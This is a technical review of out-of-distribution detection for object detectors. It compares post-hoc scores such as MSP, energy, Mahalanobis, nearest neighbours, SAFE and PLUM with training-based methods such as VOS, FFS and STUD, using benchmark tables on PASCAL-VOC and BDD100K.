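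One study concluded that none of the detector designs it examined solves the problem of objects outside the training classes. A Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC labelled an elephant as a cow with a confidence of 0.96, and RetinaNet made a similar mistake on another image with a confidence of 0.77. A background class can't represent everything outside the training classes, because no training set contains examples of every other kind of object.

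### What newer YOLO and transformer detectors do

The same errors persist in newer designs. Wu and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 images without known objects. One contains near unknowns, and the other contains far unknowns and scenes with no recognisable object. They ran YOLOv10, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, with a confidence threshold of 0.25. Every detection was an error because the images contained no known objects:

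| Detector | PASCAL-VOC, near | PASCAL-VOC, far | BDD100K, near | BDD100K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 946 | 440 | 701 | 666 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,150 | 1,335 | 2,576 | 1,634 |
| RT-DETR | 2,311 | 1,589 | 3,145 | 1,220 |

All three detectors made more errors on near unknowns, which resemble known classes, than on far ones, whichever classes they had learned. The resemblance can be fairly loose. Detectors trained on BDD100K often labelled horses as pedestrians, and one produced more than 1,000 such boxes on a collection of horse photographs.

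YOLOv10 had the lowest count in every column, but it may have ignored more objects, so the counts don't show that it is the safest detector. A confidence threshold of 0.25 also may not be equally strict for all three designs. The table counts boxes, so one object can contribute several errors, and in the far set phantom detections add to the total.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, avoided some of these problems by following objects instead of counting boxes. They traced 15,704 labelled unknown objects through a detector that starts from random boxes and refines them in six stages. The detector had labels for only 20 known classes. For 32.7% of the unknown objects, no refined box reached an IoU of 0.5. The other 67.3% had at least one such box, always labelled as a known class. For example, the detector labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases.

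The 67.3% overstates how many false names would appear in practice, because Zhang and colleagues counted boxes of any confidence, and a detector with a confidence threshold would discard some of them. The figure is better read as the largest share of unknown objects that a check on this detector's boxes could catch.

They then added a "not known" output, which covered both unknown objects and background. Nearly all the objects with a suitable box now had one labelled "not known", yet only 0.52% of the unknown objects appeared in the final output. The detector kept only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and most of these were patches of background. The median "not known" score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unknown objects scored lower because they often resemble a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse. A detector can therefore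 also lose an object at the limit on boxes per image, and some methods for recovering missed objects start at that step.

### A simple audit

Published rates depend on the detector, its settings and the test objects, so anyone planning to use an OOD check should first count the outcomes on their own detector. They can do this without an OOD check, but they need images with boxes around both known and unknown objects.

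1. Run the detector with its normal settings and save the output.
2. Run it again with the confidence threshold close to zero and save those boxes too. If the software allows it, also save the boxes from before non-maximum suppression and before the limit on boxes per image.
3. Match the normal output to the labelled objects, known and unknown together, at an IoU of at least 0.5. Use each box only once, for the object it fits best. Otherwise a correct box around a rider might also count as a detection of the horse.
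4. Count each unknown object with a match as "known class" and record the class name.
5. Look for the remaining unknown objects among the extra boxes. Count those with a match as "discarded" and the rest as "never boxed".
6. Inspect the normal detections that match no labelled object. Some are phantoms, but others will be loose boxes around a labelled object or good boxes around an object that the annotators missed.

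Montoya and colleagues use the same IoU threshold to separate misclassified unknown objects from ignored ones. Their "ignored" group combines objects the detector discarded with objects it never boxed, and the second run separates the two.

Suppose an audit of 200 unknown objects finds that the detector labels 70 as a known class, discards 50 because they score below the confidence threshold, and never draws a box around the other 80. An out-of-distribution check on the detector's output could then flag at most 70 of the 200 objects, or 35%. A check that catches 90% of those 70 would flag 63, an unknown recall of about 32%. Lowering the threshold could raise the maximum to 120 objects, or 60%, but it would also let through more boxes that contain no object and more wrong detections of known objects. Finding the remaining 80 would require a different detector or a separate way of locating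 objects.

Whether an object counts as "discarded" or "never boxed" depends on how many boxes the second run keeps. With thousands of boxes per image, some will fit an object by chance. Whoever runs the audit should therefore set that number in advance and use it for every detector they compare.

Running the same count on known objects of similar size provides a baseline. If the detector fails to box 40% of the unknown objects but also 35% of the known ones, it probably misses most of the unknown objects because they are small or partly hidden, not because they are unknown. A higher image resolution might recover those objects, but an OOD check wouldn't.

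## Scoring detected boxes without retraining

A developer can add an OOD check to a trained detector without retraining it, by turning some of the numbers it computes for each box into an ID score. The boxes, class names and mAP stay the same, so these post-hoc checks are the easiest to try.

The procedure is the same for all of them:

1. Run the detector with its normal settings and keep the detections that survive the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression.
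2. For each detection, read the class logits or the feature vector and compute the ID score S(x, b).
3. Repeat both steps on held-out images. Keep the detections that match a labelled object of a known class, and choose the cut-off γ so that 95% of them score at least γ.
4. In use, flag every detection that scores below γ as unknown.

With 2,000 held-out detections, γ is the 101st lowest score, which leaves 100 below it. The held-out images must be new to the detector because it usually fits its training images better than others. Scores from training images would make γ too high, and the check would then reject more than 5% of known objects in use. False detections left in the held-out set have low scores, which lower γ and let more unknown objects pass.

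Setting γ requires no unknown objects, though testing the result does. The usual 95% acceptance rate for known objects may be far too low for driving. With ten frames a second and twelve known objects in each, accepting 99% instead would cut false alarms from about six a second to about one, but would also miss more unknown objects.

### Scores from the class outputs

The simplest ID score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

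S(x, b) = max_k p_k

where k runs over the known classes. In a Faster R-CNN this is the confidence that the detection has already used to pass the confidence threshold, so a cut-off on MSP amounts to a second, stricter confidence threshold. The moose from the previous section scores 0.93 and the real horse above 0.999.

The energy score uses the logits before the softmax removes their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy so that known data have low values. With the sign reversed and their temperature setting at its usual value of 1, the ID score is

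S(x, b) = log Σ_k exp(f_k)

where f_k is the logit of known class k for this box. Background is left out of the sum. For the moose, with logits of 4, −1 and 0, the score is log(e⁴ + e⁻¹ + e⁰) ≈ 4.02. For the horse, whose largest logit is 9, it is 9.00. If 95% of held-out known objects score at least 5.5, the check flags the moose and accepts the horse. It also flags a distant horse whose logits reach only 5.

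The two scores are closely related. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp over all outputs, including background. This is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07 for the moose and almost exactly 0 for the horse, so the subtraction removes most of the difference between them. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on two real images. An image classifier gave a known object a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, using energy instead of softmax confidence reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

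Detectors show a similar pattern. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) computed both scores for the same Faster R-CNN detections on the VOS benchmark. With PASCAL-VOC as known data and MS-COCO as unknown data, energy lowered FPR95 from 72.0% to 57.4%, while AUROC stayed between 83% and 84%. Energy therefore helps mainly near the usual cut-off and does little for the overall ranking.

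Energy can fail badly on detectors that score each class independently. Montoya and colleagues tested near unknowns from MS-COCO on detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC. Energy had an AUROC of 57.0% on YOLOv8 and 68.1% on RT-DETR, compared with 85.2% and 94.2% for MSP. This is probably because Liu and colleagues' justification for energy assumes training with a softmax loss, which raises the log-sum-exp of known objects. Training with independent yes-or-no losses does not guarantee this. Even with a softmax, nothing in ordinary training keeps the logits of unknown objects low.

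Randomly varying a detector's weights makes the energy score slightly better at identifying unknown objects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Object Detection through Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation*, drew the weights of chosen layers from a distribution centred on their trained values and then computed the energy score. With MS-COCO as unknown data, FPR95 fell from 56.9% to 54.8% for PASCAL-VOC and from 60.1% to 56.4% for BDD100K.

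### Scores from distances between features

A detector can label a moose as a horse with high confidence even when the moose's features are unlike those of any horse in the training images. Distance-based scores measure this mismatch by comparing the box's feature vector z, traditionally taken from the layer just before the class outputs, with the vectors of known objects.

The Mahalanobis score summarises the known objects by an average vector μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages:

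S(x, b) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where known objects vary little. Suppose a feature vector has two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 4 and 0.25 among known objects. If the moose differs from the average horse by 2 in the first entry, its squared distance is 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. The same difference in the second entry gives 2²/0.25 = 16.

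The Mahalanobis distance works best if each class's features follow a normal distribution and all classes share the same covariance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier's features for normality and found that no class passed. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the shared covariance often fits poorly too, and that dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the distance consistently improves detection.

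Sun and colleagues avoid the assumption about shape. They store the unit-length feature vectors of all training examples and measure the distance from a new vector to its k-th nearest neighbour:

S(x, b) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

Because all the vectors have length 1, the distance depends only on the angle between them. It is 0.35 for vectors 20 degrees apart and 1 for vectors 60 degrees apart. Using a k larger than 1 prevents a single odd training example from making an unknown object look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with 50,000 training images. The check has to store and search the training vectors, but fast search libraries keep the delay to milliseconds.

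In their test on an ordinary image classifier, the average FPR95 was 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better on three of the five OOD datasets, but it accepted as known 83.5% of the images in a set of scene photographs, compared with 47.8% for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours seem safer when nobody knows what the unknown objects will look like.

On the VOS benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that performance depended even more on the data. With MS-COCO as the unknown data, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 88.1% when BDD100K was the known data, but only 58.0% when PASCAL-VOC was, which is not far above chance. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 90.1% for BDD100K and 84.7% for PASCAL-VOC.

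### Detectors without a feature vector for each box

MSP and energy need only the class outputs, which every detector provides. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores need a feature vector for each box. Faster R-CNN computes one in its second stage, and RT-DETR has one for each query. According to Montoya and colleagues, YOLOv8 has no final fully connected layer and no other features that belong directly to a single detection.

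One workaround is to take the box's features from an earlier layer. This involves placing the predicted box on a feature map, sampling the area under it with RoIAlign, and averaging the sampled values. RoIAlign interpolates between grid positions instead of rounding to them. The method works with any detector that has a convolutional feature map, though the developer has to extract the map from inside the network.

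Scores from pooled features do better than MSP on some detectors and worse on others. On a YOLOv8 trained on PASCAL-VOC, one such score had an AUROC of 78.6% for near unknowns from MS-COCO, compared with 85.2% for MSP. On a YOLOv8 trained on BDD100K, Montoya and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.2% for a Mahalanobis distance, which has to use pooled features on this detector, and 69.4% for MSP. Even with BDD100K, the pooled-feature check found only 4.8% of the labelled unknown objects. Almost all the others were missed because the detector had not boxed them, not because it had mistaken them for a known class.

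A method listed as "kNN on YOLOv8" may score the whole image rather than individual boxes. The version in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) pools features across the image and measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training image at each scale.

### SAFE and the backbone layers

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) also relies on features pooled from the backbone. Previous checks for detectors had used only the final classification layers, but Wilson and colleagues argued that certain earlier layers respond more strongly to unfamiliar input.

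The chosen layers combine a residual connection with batch normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between images in later layers. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages and variances measured on known data. Unknown objects have different statistics, so their rescaled values can become unusually large. A standard ResNet-50 backbone has four convolutional layers with both components.

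For each detection, SAFE pools the features under the box from all four layers and joins them into one long vector. A small three-layer network turns this vector into a score between 0 and 1. The detector doesn't need training, but this network does, and training it requires examples of something other than normal known objects.

Wilson and colleagues made those examples from the training images. They calculated how a change in each pixel would affect the detector's error, then shifted every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

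x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

where J is the detector's loss. They pooled features from the clean and altered images using the same boxes, and trained the small network to tell them apart. An altered horse is still a horse, so the network never learns what a new class looks like. It learns to recognise disturbed activations, in the hope that real unknown objects disturb them in a similar way.

ε must be large enough for the change to be detectable but small enough not to destroy the picture. Wilson and colleagues used 8 for ResNet-50 and found good results between 4 and 8 on both known datasets.

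The table compares their results, averaged over five training runs, with those Lee and colleagues obtained in 2026 using the published version of the small network. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

| Known data, unknown data | SAFE, 2022 | SAFE, 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | 80.3 / 47.4 | 78.6 / 51.1 |
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | 92.3 / 20.1 | 90.7 / 24.0 |
| BDD100K, MS-COCO | 89.0 / 32.6 | 92.0 / 23.9 |
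| BDD100K, OpenImages | 94.6 / 16.0 | 95.3 / 14.0 |

The results held up fairly well, though they were slightly worse for PASCAL-VOC and better for BDD100K. The gap between the two unknown datasets is harder to explain if SAFE responds only to objects. Lee and colleagues found signs that it also responds partly to which dataset an image comes from.

The evidence for SAFE's choice of four layers is mixed. With PASCAL-VOC as known data and OpenImages as unknown data, random sets of sixteen other layers had an AUROC of 73.0%, far below SAFE's 92.3%. But a set of twelve layers with residual connections reached 91.3%, and on MS-COCO it slightly outperformed SAFE, 81.9% to 80.3%. The backbone clearly holds useful information, including outside the four chosen layers.

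### PLUM: comparing a box with similar boxes

All the checks so far apply one cut-off to every box, which can cause errors when the score depends on the box as well as the object in it. For example, a distant horse occupies few pixels, and its features may be far from those of the average horse for that reason alone.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example in which half of the known objects and half of the unknown objects are in small boxes, and the rest are in large ones. The distances of known objects average 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones. Unknown objects average 2 more for each box size, at 12 and 2, and every group has a standard deviation of 1.

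A single cut-off that accepts 95% of known objects falls at a distance of 11.28. It rejects 10% of the small known objects and almost none of the large ones. It also accepts every large unknown object, because a distance of 2 is well below the cut-off. Overall, it accepts 62% of unknown objects. Using a separate cut-off for each size reduces this to 36% and wrongly rejects 5% of known objects of each size.

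The AUROC rises from 71% to 92%. When a known and an unknown object have boxes of the same size, the known one has the higher ID score 92% of the time. With a single ranking, only half of the pairs are of this kind. A quarter compare a small known object with a large unknown one and nearly always come out wrong, while the remaining quarter nearly always come out right:

0.5 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.71

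Lee and colleagues built PLUM (Pooled, Leveled, Unit-norm Mahalanobis) on this idea. It ranks each box only against known-class boxes of a similar size. It also separates boxes that touch the edge of the image, since these often show only part of an object.

**Features and distance.** PLUM takes the output of the last backbone stage, called res5 in a ResNet-50, and samples it inside the box on a 7 by 7 grid. It averages the 49 cells into a vector of 2,048 numbers and scales the vector to unit length. In a Faster R-CNN, it uses the proposal box, which is the box the second stage takes its features from.

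The raw score s is the Mahalanobis score defined above. To estimate the class averages and the covariance, Lee and colleagues run the detector on half of the training images and group the detections by predicted class, without using labels. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably, so they blend the estimated matrix with a simple one that treats all directions alike. A standard formula sets the proportions.

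Boxes fall into eight groups, based on four size levels and whether the box touches the image border. The size level depends on the square root of the box's area, in pixels of the network's input image. The levels are below 112 pixels, 112 to 224, 224 to 448, and 448 or more. For example, a box of 300 by 100 pixels has a square root of 173 and belongs to the second level.

The raw score still varies with size within a group. Lee and colleagues use another quarter of the training images to fit, for each group, a straight line that predicts s from the logarithm of the area. The final score S is the difference between s and this prediction.

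**Rank.** The last quarter of the images supplies the reference detections. If r_1 to r_n are the scores of the references in the same group as box b, PLUM outputs

u(b) = (1 + the number of r_i that are at most S(b)) / (n + 1)

and flags the box as unknown if u is at most α, for instance 0.05. Suppose a group has 999 references and only one of them scores as low as the moose. The moose then has u = 2/1000 = 0.002. Lee and colleagues report the same value for a giraffe that the detector had labelled as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. A real horse received 0.92.

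The ranking guarantees that PLUM flags a known object with probability at most α in every group, whatever the distribution of the scores. This requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that the new object's score and the n reference scores are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. PLUM flags the object only if its score takes one of the lowest l places, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down, so the probability is at most l / (n + 1), which cannot exceed α.

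Because of the rounding, a group with fewer than 99 references has l = 0 at α = 1%, so the check can't flag anything in that group. Lee and colleagues had only 68 and 97 references for the two groups of largest boxes in BDD100K. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets. With 97 references and α = 5%, the false-alarm rate averages 4.1%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across reference sets.

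### What PLUM's tests found

Lee and colleagues first kept the distance measure fixed and changed only the boxes used for comparison. The table shows AUROC averaged over two sources of unknown data, MS-COCO and OpenImages. The false-alarm columns give the lowest and highest rates among the groups for a target rate of 5%. All figures are percentages.

| Boxes used for comparison | PASCAL-VOC, AUROC | PASCAL-VOC, false alarms | BDD100K, AUROC | BDD100K, false alarms |
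|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known-class boxes | 74.2 | 0.05–20.1 | 94.4 | 0.0–36.6 |
| Same size level | 91.8 | 2.5–6.3 | 96.2 | 3.4–36.2 |
| Same size level and border contact | 91.8 | 0.8–7.4 | 95.9 | 2.6–5.3 |
| Same group, after the line for size (PLUM) | 93.0 | 0.8–7.5 | 96.3 | 2.6–5.8 |

For PASCAL-VOC, grouping by size accounts for nearly all of the gain in AUROC. The order of boxes within a level stays the same, so the improvement comes entirely from comparisons between boxes in different levels. For BDD100K, the AUROC was already high, but a single ranking would have flagged more than a third of the known objects in one group. Grouping by size alone didn't correct this, but taking border contact into account did.

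The choice of layer matters just as much. Lee and colleagues applied the same distance to each layer of the Faster R-CNN, from early to late. "Single" means one ranking for all boxes, and "grouped" means PLUM's procedure. The values are AUROCs in percent, again averaged over the two unknown datasets.

| Layer | PASCAL-VOC, single | PASCAL-VOC, grouped | BDD100K, single | BDD100K, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
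| Backbone, res2 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 53.5 | 89.6 |
| Backbone, res3 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 51.8 | 92.3 |
| Backbone, res4 | 63.5 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| Backbone, res5 | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| Feature pyramid | 53.9 | 82.3 | not tested | not tested |
| First box layer | 54.7 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Second box layer | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Logits | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

With grouping, the AUROC rises through the backbone and falls after it. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the purpose of the later layers. The feature pyramid, which combines backbone features at several scales, and the box layers serve only to locate and classify objects from the known classes, so they don't need to preserve what distinguishes a moose from a horse. The Mahalanobis score is usually computed at the second box layer, which helps explain its poor result on PASCAL-VOC.

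The experiment doesn't prove that the later layers have lost the information. A distance combines many directions, so it can hide a difference that appears in only a few of them. A classifier trained on the same features might still find that difference, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

The two changes help much more together than separately. On PASCAL-VOC, moving from the second box layer to res5 adds 15.7 points of AUROC and grouping adds 6.5, but together they add 34.5. With a single ranking, the logits even appear to be a better choice than res5, so a developer who tests layers before dealing with box size could easily pick the wrong layer.

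The main comparison uses the same Faster R-CNN for all methods except VOS, which retrains the detector with synthetic unknowns. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

| Method | PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.2 / 72.0 | 81.4 / 74.6 | 75.9 / 80.8 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| Energy | 83.6 / 57.4 | 82.6 / 59.7 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 79.2 / 56.0 |
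| Mahalanobis | 58.0 / 96.9 | 55.4 / 97.6 | 88.1 / 57.0 | 87.1 / 59.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7 / 60.3 | 82.0 / 60.8 | 90.1 / 42.5 | 90.8 / 39.4 |
| SAFE, re-run | 78.6 / 51.1 | 90.7 / 24.0 | 92.0 / 23.9 | 95.3 / 14.0 |
| VOS | 89.6 / 46.4 | 85.7 / 54.4 | 86.5 / 45.9 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| PLUM | 91.5 / 44.2 | 94.5 / 29.3 | 95.1 / 24.4 | 97.5 / 13.9 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column, beating the next method by 1.9 to 3.8 points, but SAFE has a lower FPR95 in two columns, slightly in one and clearly in the other. PLUM's lead on OpenImages with PASCAL-VOC calls for some caution because a check on background boxes suggests that part of its score there comes from the image rather than the object.

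An FPR95 of 44.2% is still high. In the audit example from the previous section, the detector boxed 70 of 200 unknown objects. If PLUM accepted 44.2% of those boxes as known, it would flag the other 39, for an unknown recall of about 20%. PLUM can also still miss unknown objects that closely resemble known ones. Both PLUM and the single ranking accepted one zebra as known because it looked enough like a horse.

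Small errors in box position matter little. When Lee and colleagues randomly shifted the box edges so that the new boxes had an average IoU of 0.64 with the originals, PLUM's AUROC fell by at most 0.6 points.

PLUM was also tested on Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, using the output box because this detector has no proposals. It had the best AUROC in three of the four combinations; in the fourth, SAFE reached 97.5% and PLUM 95.1%. On BDD100K, PLUM's grouping lowered the average AUROC from 95.8% to 94.4%. Only 2.7% of the known-class detections there touched the image border, compared with about a third of the detections in the OOD images. A single ranking gave low scores to boxes at the border whatever they contained, which raised its AUROC on this benchmark, so the lower figure is probably the more accurate measure of how well the method detects unknown objects.

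### Where the guarantee weakens

PLUM's reference boxes come from the detector's training images. New images may produce lower scores, which would break exchangeability and raise the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues checked this on validation images. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, PLUM flagged 4.9% of the detections on PASCAL-VOC and 5.0% on BDD100K, and the highest rate in any group was 7.5%. The difference between training and validation images therefore did little harm.

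But those validation images come from the same datasets as the training images. A new camera, city or season could shift the scores much further, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. A developer can reduce the risk by collecting reference detections with the vehicle's own camera in the places where it will drive. Removing false detections from this set by hand would also help, since PLUM keeps every detection on the training images, right or wrong.

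The guarantee also applies to one box at a time. Lee and colleagues treat the boxes in an image as independent, but errors on different boxes can occur together, so a false-alarm rate of 5% over a whole day could mean hours with no false alarms followed by minutes in which half the cars are flagged.

Even with the same false-alarm rate in every group, PLUM finds unknown objects better in some groups than in others. With PASCAL-VOC as known data and MS-COCO as unknown data, the AUROC was 84.8% for the smallest boxes away from the border and 94.2% for boxes of 224 to 448 pixels. Boxes cut off by the border were generally harder than whole ones of the same size. With BDD100K as known data and MS-COCO as unknown data, the AUROC for the smallest boxes was 95.9% away from the border and 90.5% at it. On a road, an animal in the distance has a small box, and one stepping into view from the side has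 a box that touches the border.

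## Training a detector against synthetic unknowns

Ordinary training never shows a detector an object that it should recognise as unknown, but retraining can supply such examples. Outlier exposure, an older technique for classifiers, adds a second set of real images and trains the model to be uncertain about them. Doing this for a detector means collecting those images and removing every known object from them, so many researchers instead make synthetic unknowns from feature vectors, video frames or generated images. They disagree about whether the detector should learn to give an unknown object a low ID score, ignore it as background, or box it and label it unknown.

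### How VOS makes its unknowns

VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, never creates a picture of an unknown object. Du and colleagues work with the feature vector of each box, the 1,024 numbers that a Faster R-CNN computes just before its class outputs. During training, VOS repeats three steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each known class k, with its own average μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. This is the same model that the Mahalanobis score uses. Because the features change as the detector learns, VOS estimates the distributions from a queue of recent objects, up to 1,000 per class for PASCAL-VOC and 300 for BDD100K, where some classes have few boxes.
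2. It draws 10,000 random vectors from each class's distribution.
3. It keeps the vectors v whose likelihood under that distribution is below a small limit ε. In practice, Du and colleagues set ε so that only the least likely of the 10,000 remains.

The least likely vector is the one with the largest Mahalanobis distance from the class average. If the features followed the Gaussian, a typical vector with 1,024 entries would lie at a distance of about 32, and the farthest of 10,000 at only about 35. The virtual unknowns therefore lie just outside the known objects, as Du and colleagues intended, since the detector would learn little from very distant examples that are easy to recognize. In a tuning test, keeping ten vectors per class instead of one raised FPR95 from 54.7% to 76.3%, although the results for intermediate numbers of vectors were erratic.

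### The training loss and the final score

A virtual unknown has no pixels and no box, so VOS feeds it straight into the class layer, which returns a logit f_k for each known class. From these logits it computes a weighted energy:

E = −log Σ_k w_k exp(f_k)

Apart from the weights, this is the energy-based ID score with its sign reversed, so known objects should have low values. The detector learns the weights w_k, which follow the number of training objects in each class. Fixing them all at 1 raised FPR95 from 47.5% to 51.6% on PASCAL-VOC and from 44.3% to 49.3% on BDD100K.

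The stated aim is negative energy for known objects and positive energy for virtual unknowns. Du and colleagues first write it as an objective that adds two shares:

(share of virtual unknowns with E > 0) + (share of known objects with E ≤ 0)

The signs are reversed if the formula is read as a loss. Both shares count correct outcomes, so minimising them would train the detector to do the opposite of what is intended. A loss should count virtual unknowns with E ≤ 0 and known objects with E > 0. Du reprints the formula unchanged in the 2025 dissertation.

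The slip does not affect the training, which replaces the counts with a smooth logistic loss. A small two-layer network φ converts the energy into a single number, and a sigmoid turns that number into p, the estimated probability that the object is known:

p = exp(−φ(E)) / (1 + exp(−φ(E)))

L_uncertainty = mean of −log(1 − p) over virtual unknowns + mean of −log p over known objects

This loss, Equation 5 in the paper, agrees with the stated aim and is the right starting point for reimplementing VOS. A virtual unknown with p = 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with p = 0.1 adds only 0.11.

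The full training loss is

L = L_class + L_box + β · L_uncertainty

with β = 0.1. VOS adds the last term only after two thirds of the training, when the known classes have formed separate clusters. Starting at iteration 2,000 of 18,000 gave an FPR95 of 60.0%, against 54.7% for a start at iteration 12,000. Raising β to 0.5 ruined the detector, with an mAP of 36.4% and an FPR95 of 99.3%.

Du and colleagues chose these settings using PASCAL-VOC images with speckle noise as the unknown data, which kept the real test sets out of the tuning. But adding noise doesn't change an object's class, so the settings may work better for detecting corrupted images than for detecting objects from new classes.

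In use, p is the ID score, with the cut-off γ chosen as usual.

### What VOS achieved in 2022

The table compares VOS with the plain energy score on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

| Known data, unknown data | Energy score | VOS |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | 83.69 / 56.89 | 88.70 / 47.53 |
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | 82.98 / 58.69 | 85.23 / 51.33 |
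| BDD100K, MS-COCO | 77.48 / 60.06 | 86.87 / 44.27 |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | 79.60 / 54.97 | 88.52 / 35.54 |

Accuracy on known classes did not drop. The mAP rose from 48.7% to 48.9% on PASCAL-VOC and from 31.2% to 31.3% on BDD100K. Training on real unknown objects from OpenImages gave an AUROC of 90.2% on the first combination, only slightly better than the 88.7% that VOS reached without them.

On BDD100K, CSI was a stronger competitor to VOS than the energy score was. CSI retrains the detector with rotated images, and its FPR95 was 47.1% on MS-COCO and 37.1% on OpenImages. VOS's FPR95 was less than 3 points lower on both, and it varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. CSI did reduce accuracy on known classes somewhat, to an mAP of 30.6%.

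These figures are now mainly of historical interest. PLUM, which leaves the detector frozen, beat VOS on all four combinations in the 2026 comparison described earlier, and VOS performs worse when the known and unknown objects come from the same dataset. Its results also depend on the detector. On Deformable DETR with MS-COCO as unknown data, Du reports that VOS has an FPR95 of 76.4% when BDD100K is the known data and 97.5% when PASCAL-VOC is, which means that in the second case the check accepted nearly every unknown object.

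### Does it matter where the unknowns come from?

Du and colleagues kept the VOS loss and replaced the virtual unknowns with other examples, using PASCAL-VOC as known data and MS-COCO as unknown data:

| Training unknowns | AUROC, % | mAP, % |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 88.7 | 48.9 |
| Random Gaussian noise | 86.0 | 48.5 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 83.7 | 48.5 |
| Proposals with a high background score | 77.3 | 48.5 |
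| Known-object features with noise added | 68.0 | 48.7 |
| Randomly chosen background proposals | 66.0 | 48.5 |
| All background proposals | 63.5 | 48.1 |
| Blends of known objects (better of two settings) | 64.0 | 46.9 |

The energy score reached 83.7% without retraining, and only VOS and pure noise improved on it. Training on noise, which resembles no object, achieved nearly half of VOS's gain. Background proposals made detection noticeably worse, even though they are the easiest examples to collect.

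Adding an "unknown" class also worked poorly. Training the detector to classify the virtual unknowns as class K + 1 raised FPR95 from 47.5% to 65.3% on PASCAL-VOC and from 44.3% to 53.0% on BDD100K, and lowered mAP by 1.9 and 1.2 points respectively. Du and colleagues attribute this to the harder classification task.

In *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) criticize VOS for fitting a separate Gaussian to each class. A feature vector that is unlikely for a horse may be ordinary for a cow, in which case VOS would train the detector to reject cows. This should be rare when the classes are well separated and the vectors have 1,024 features. But their plots for PASCAL-VOC show that likelihoods from VOS's Gaussians separate known objects from synthetic unknowns much less clearly than likelihoods from their method, FFS.

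FFS models the features of all known classes jointly, using a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps them to one standard Gaussian. Because the mapping is invertible, FFS can draw a random vector, convert it back into features and calculate their exact likelihood under the flow. It draws a few hundred and trains on the least likely. In a comparison using PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO in *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025), FFS has an FPR95 of 44.2%, against 47.8% for VOS. *ALOOD* (2026) describes other successors to VOS that generate the features with diffusion models or principal component analysis. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) still builds on VOS's energy-based training.

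Driving videos are full of unlabelled objects such as billboards and traffic cones. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced STUD, a method that uses these objects as unknowns in training. For each known object in a frame, STUD collects proposals from three other frames, at most nine frames away. It ranks the proposals by energy and keeps those between the 40th and 60th percentiles, to avoid both known objects and plain background. It then averages their features, with weights proportional to exp(s), where s is the squared distance from the known object. Proposals at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 get weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The result is a blend, for instance mostly billboard with a little tree. The detector learns to score this blend as unknown through a loss much like that of VOS.

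On BDD100K with MS-COCO as unknown data, STUD lowered FPR95 from 78.4% for the energy score to 52.2%. The mAP fell from 31.0% to 30.5%, and training took 10.1 hours instead of 9.1. With unknown objects from nuImages, another driving dataset, FPR95 fell only from 86.0% to 77.6%. Without the selection by energy, FPR95 on MS-COCO was 62.2%. These figures aren't comparable with those for VOS, since the energy score alone had an FPR95 of 60.1% in the VOS paper and 78.4% in the STUD paper.

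On MS-COCO, noise again performed well, with an AUROC of 83.6%, compared with 73.8% for the energy score and 85.7% for STUD. Most of STUD's gain over the energy score therefore did not depend on video. On nuImages, noise achieved about half of STUD's gain.

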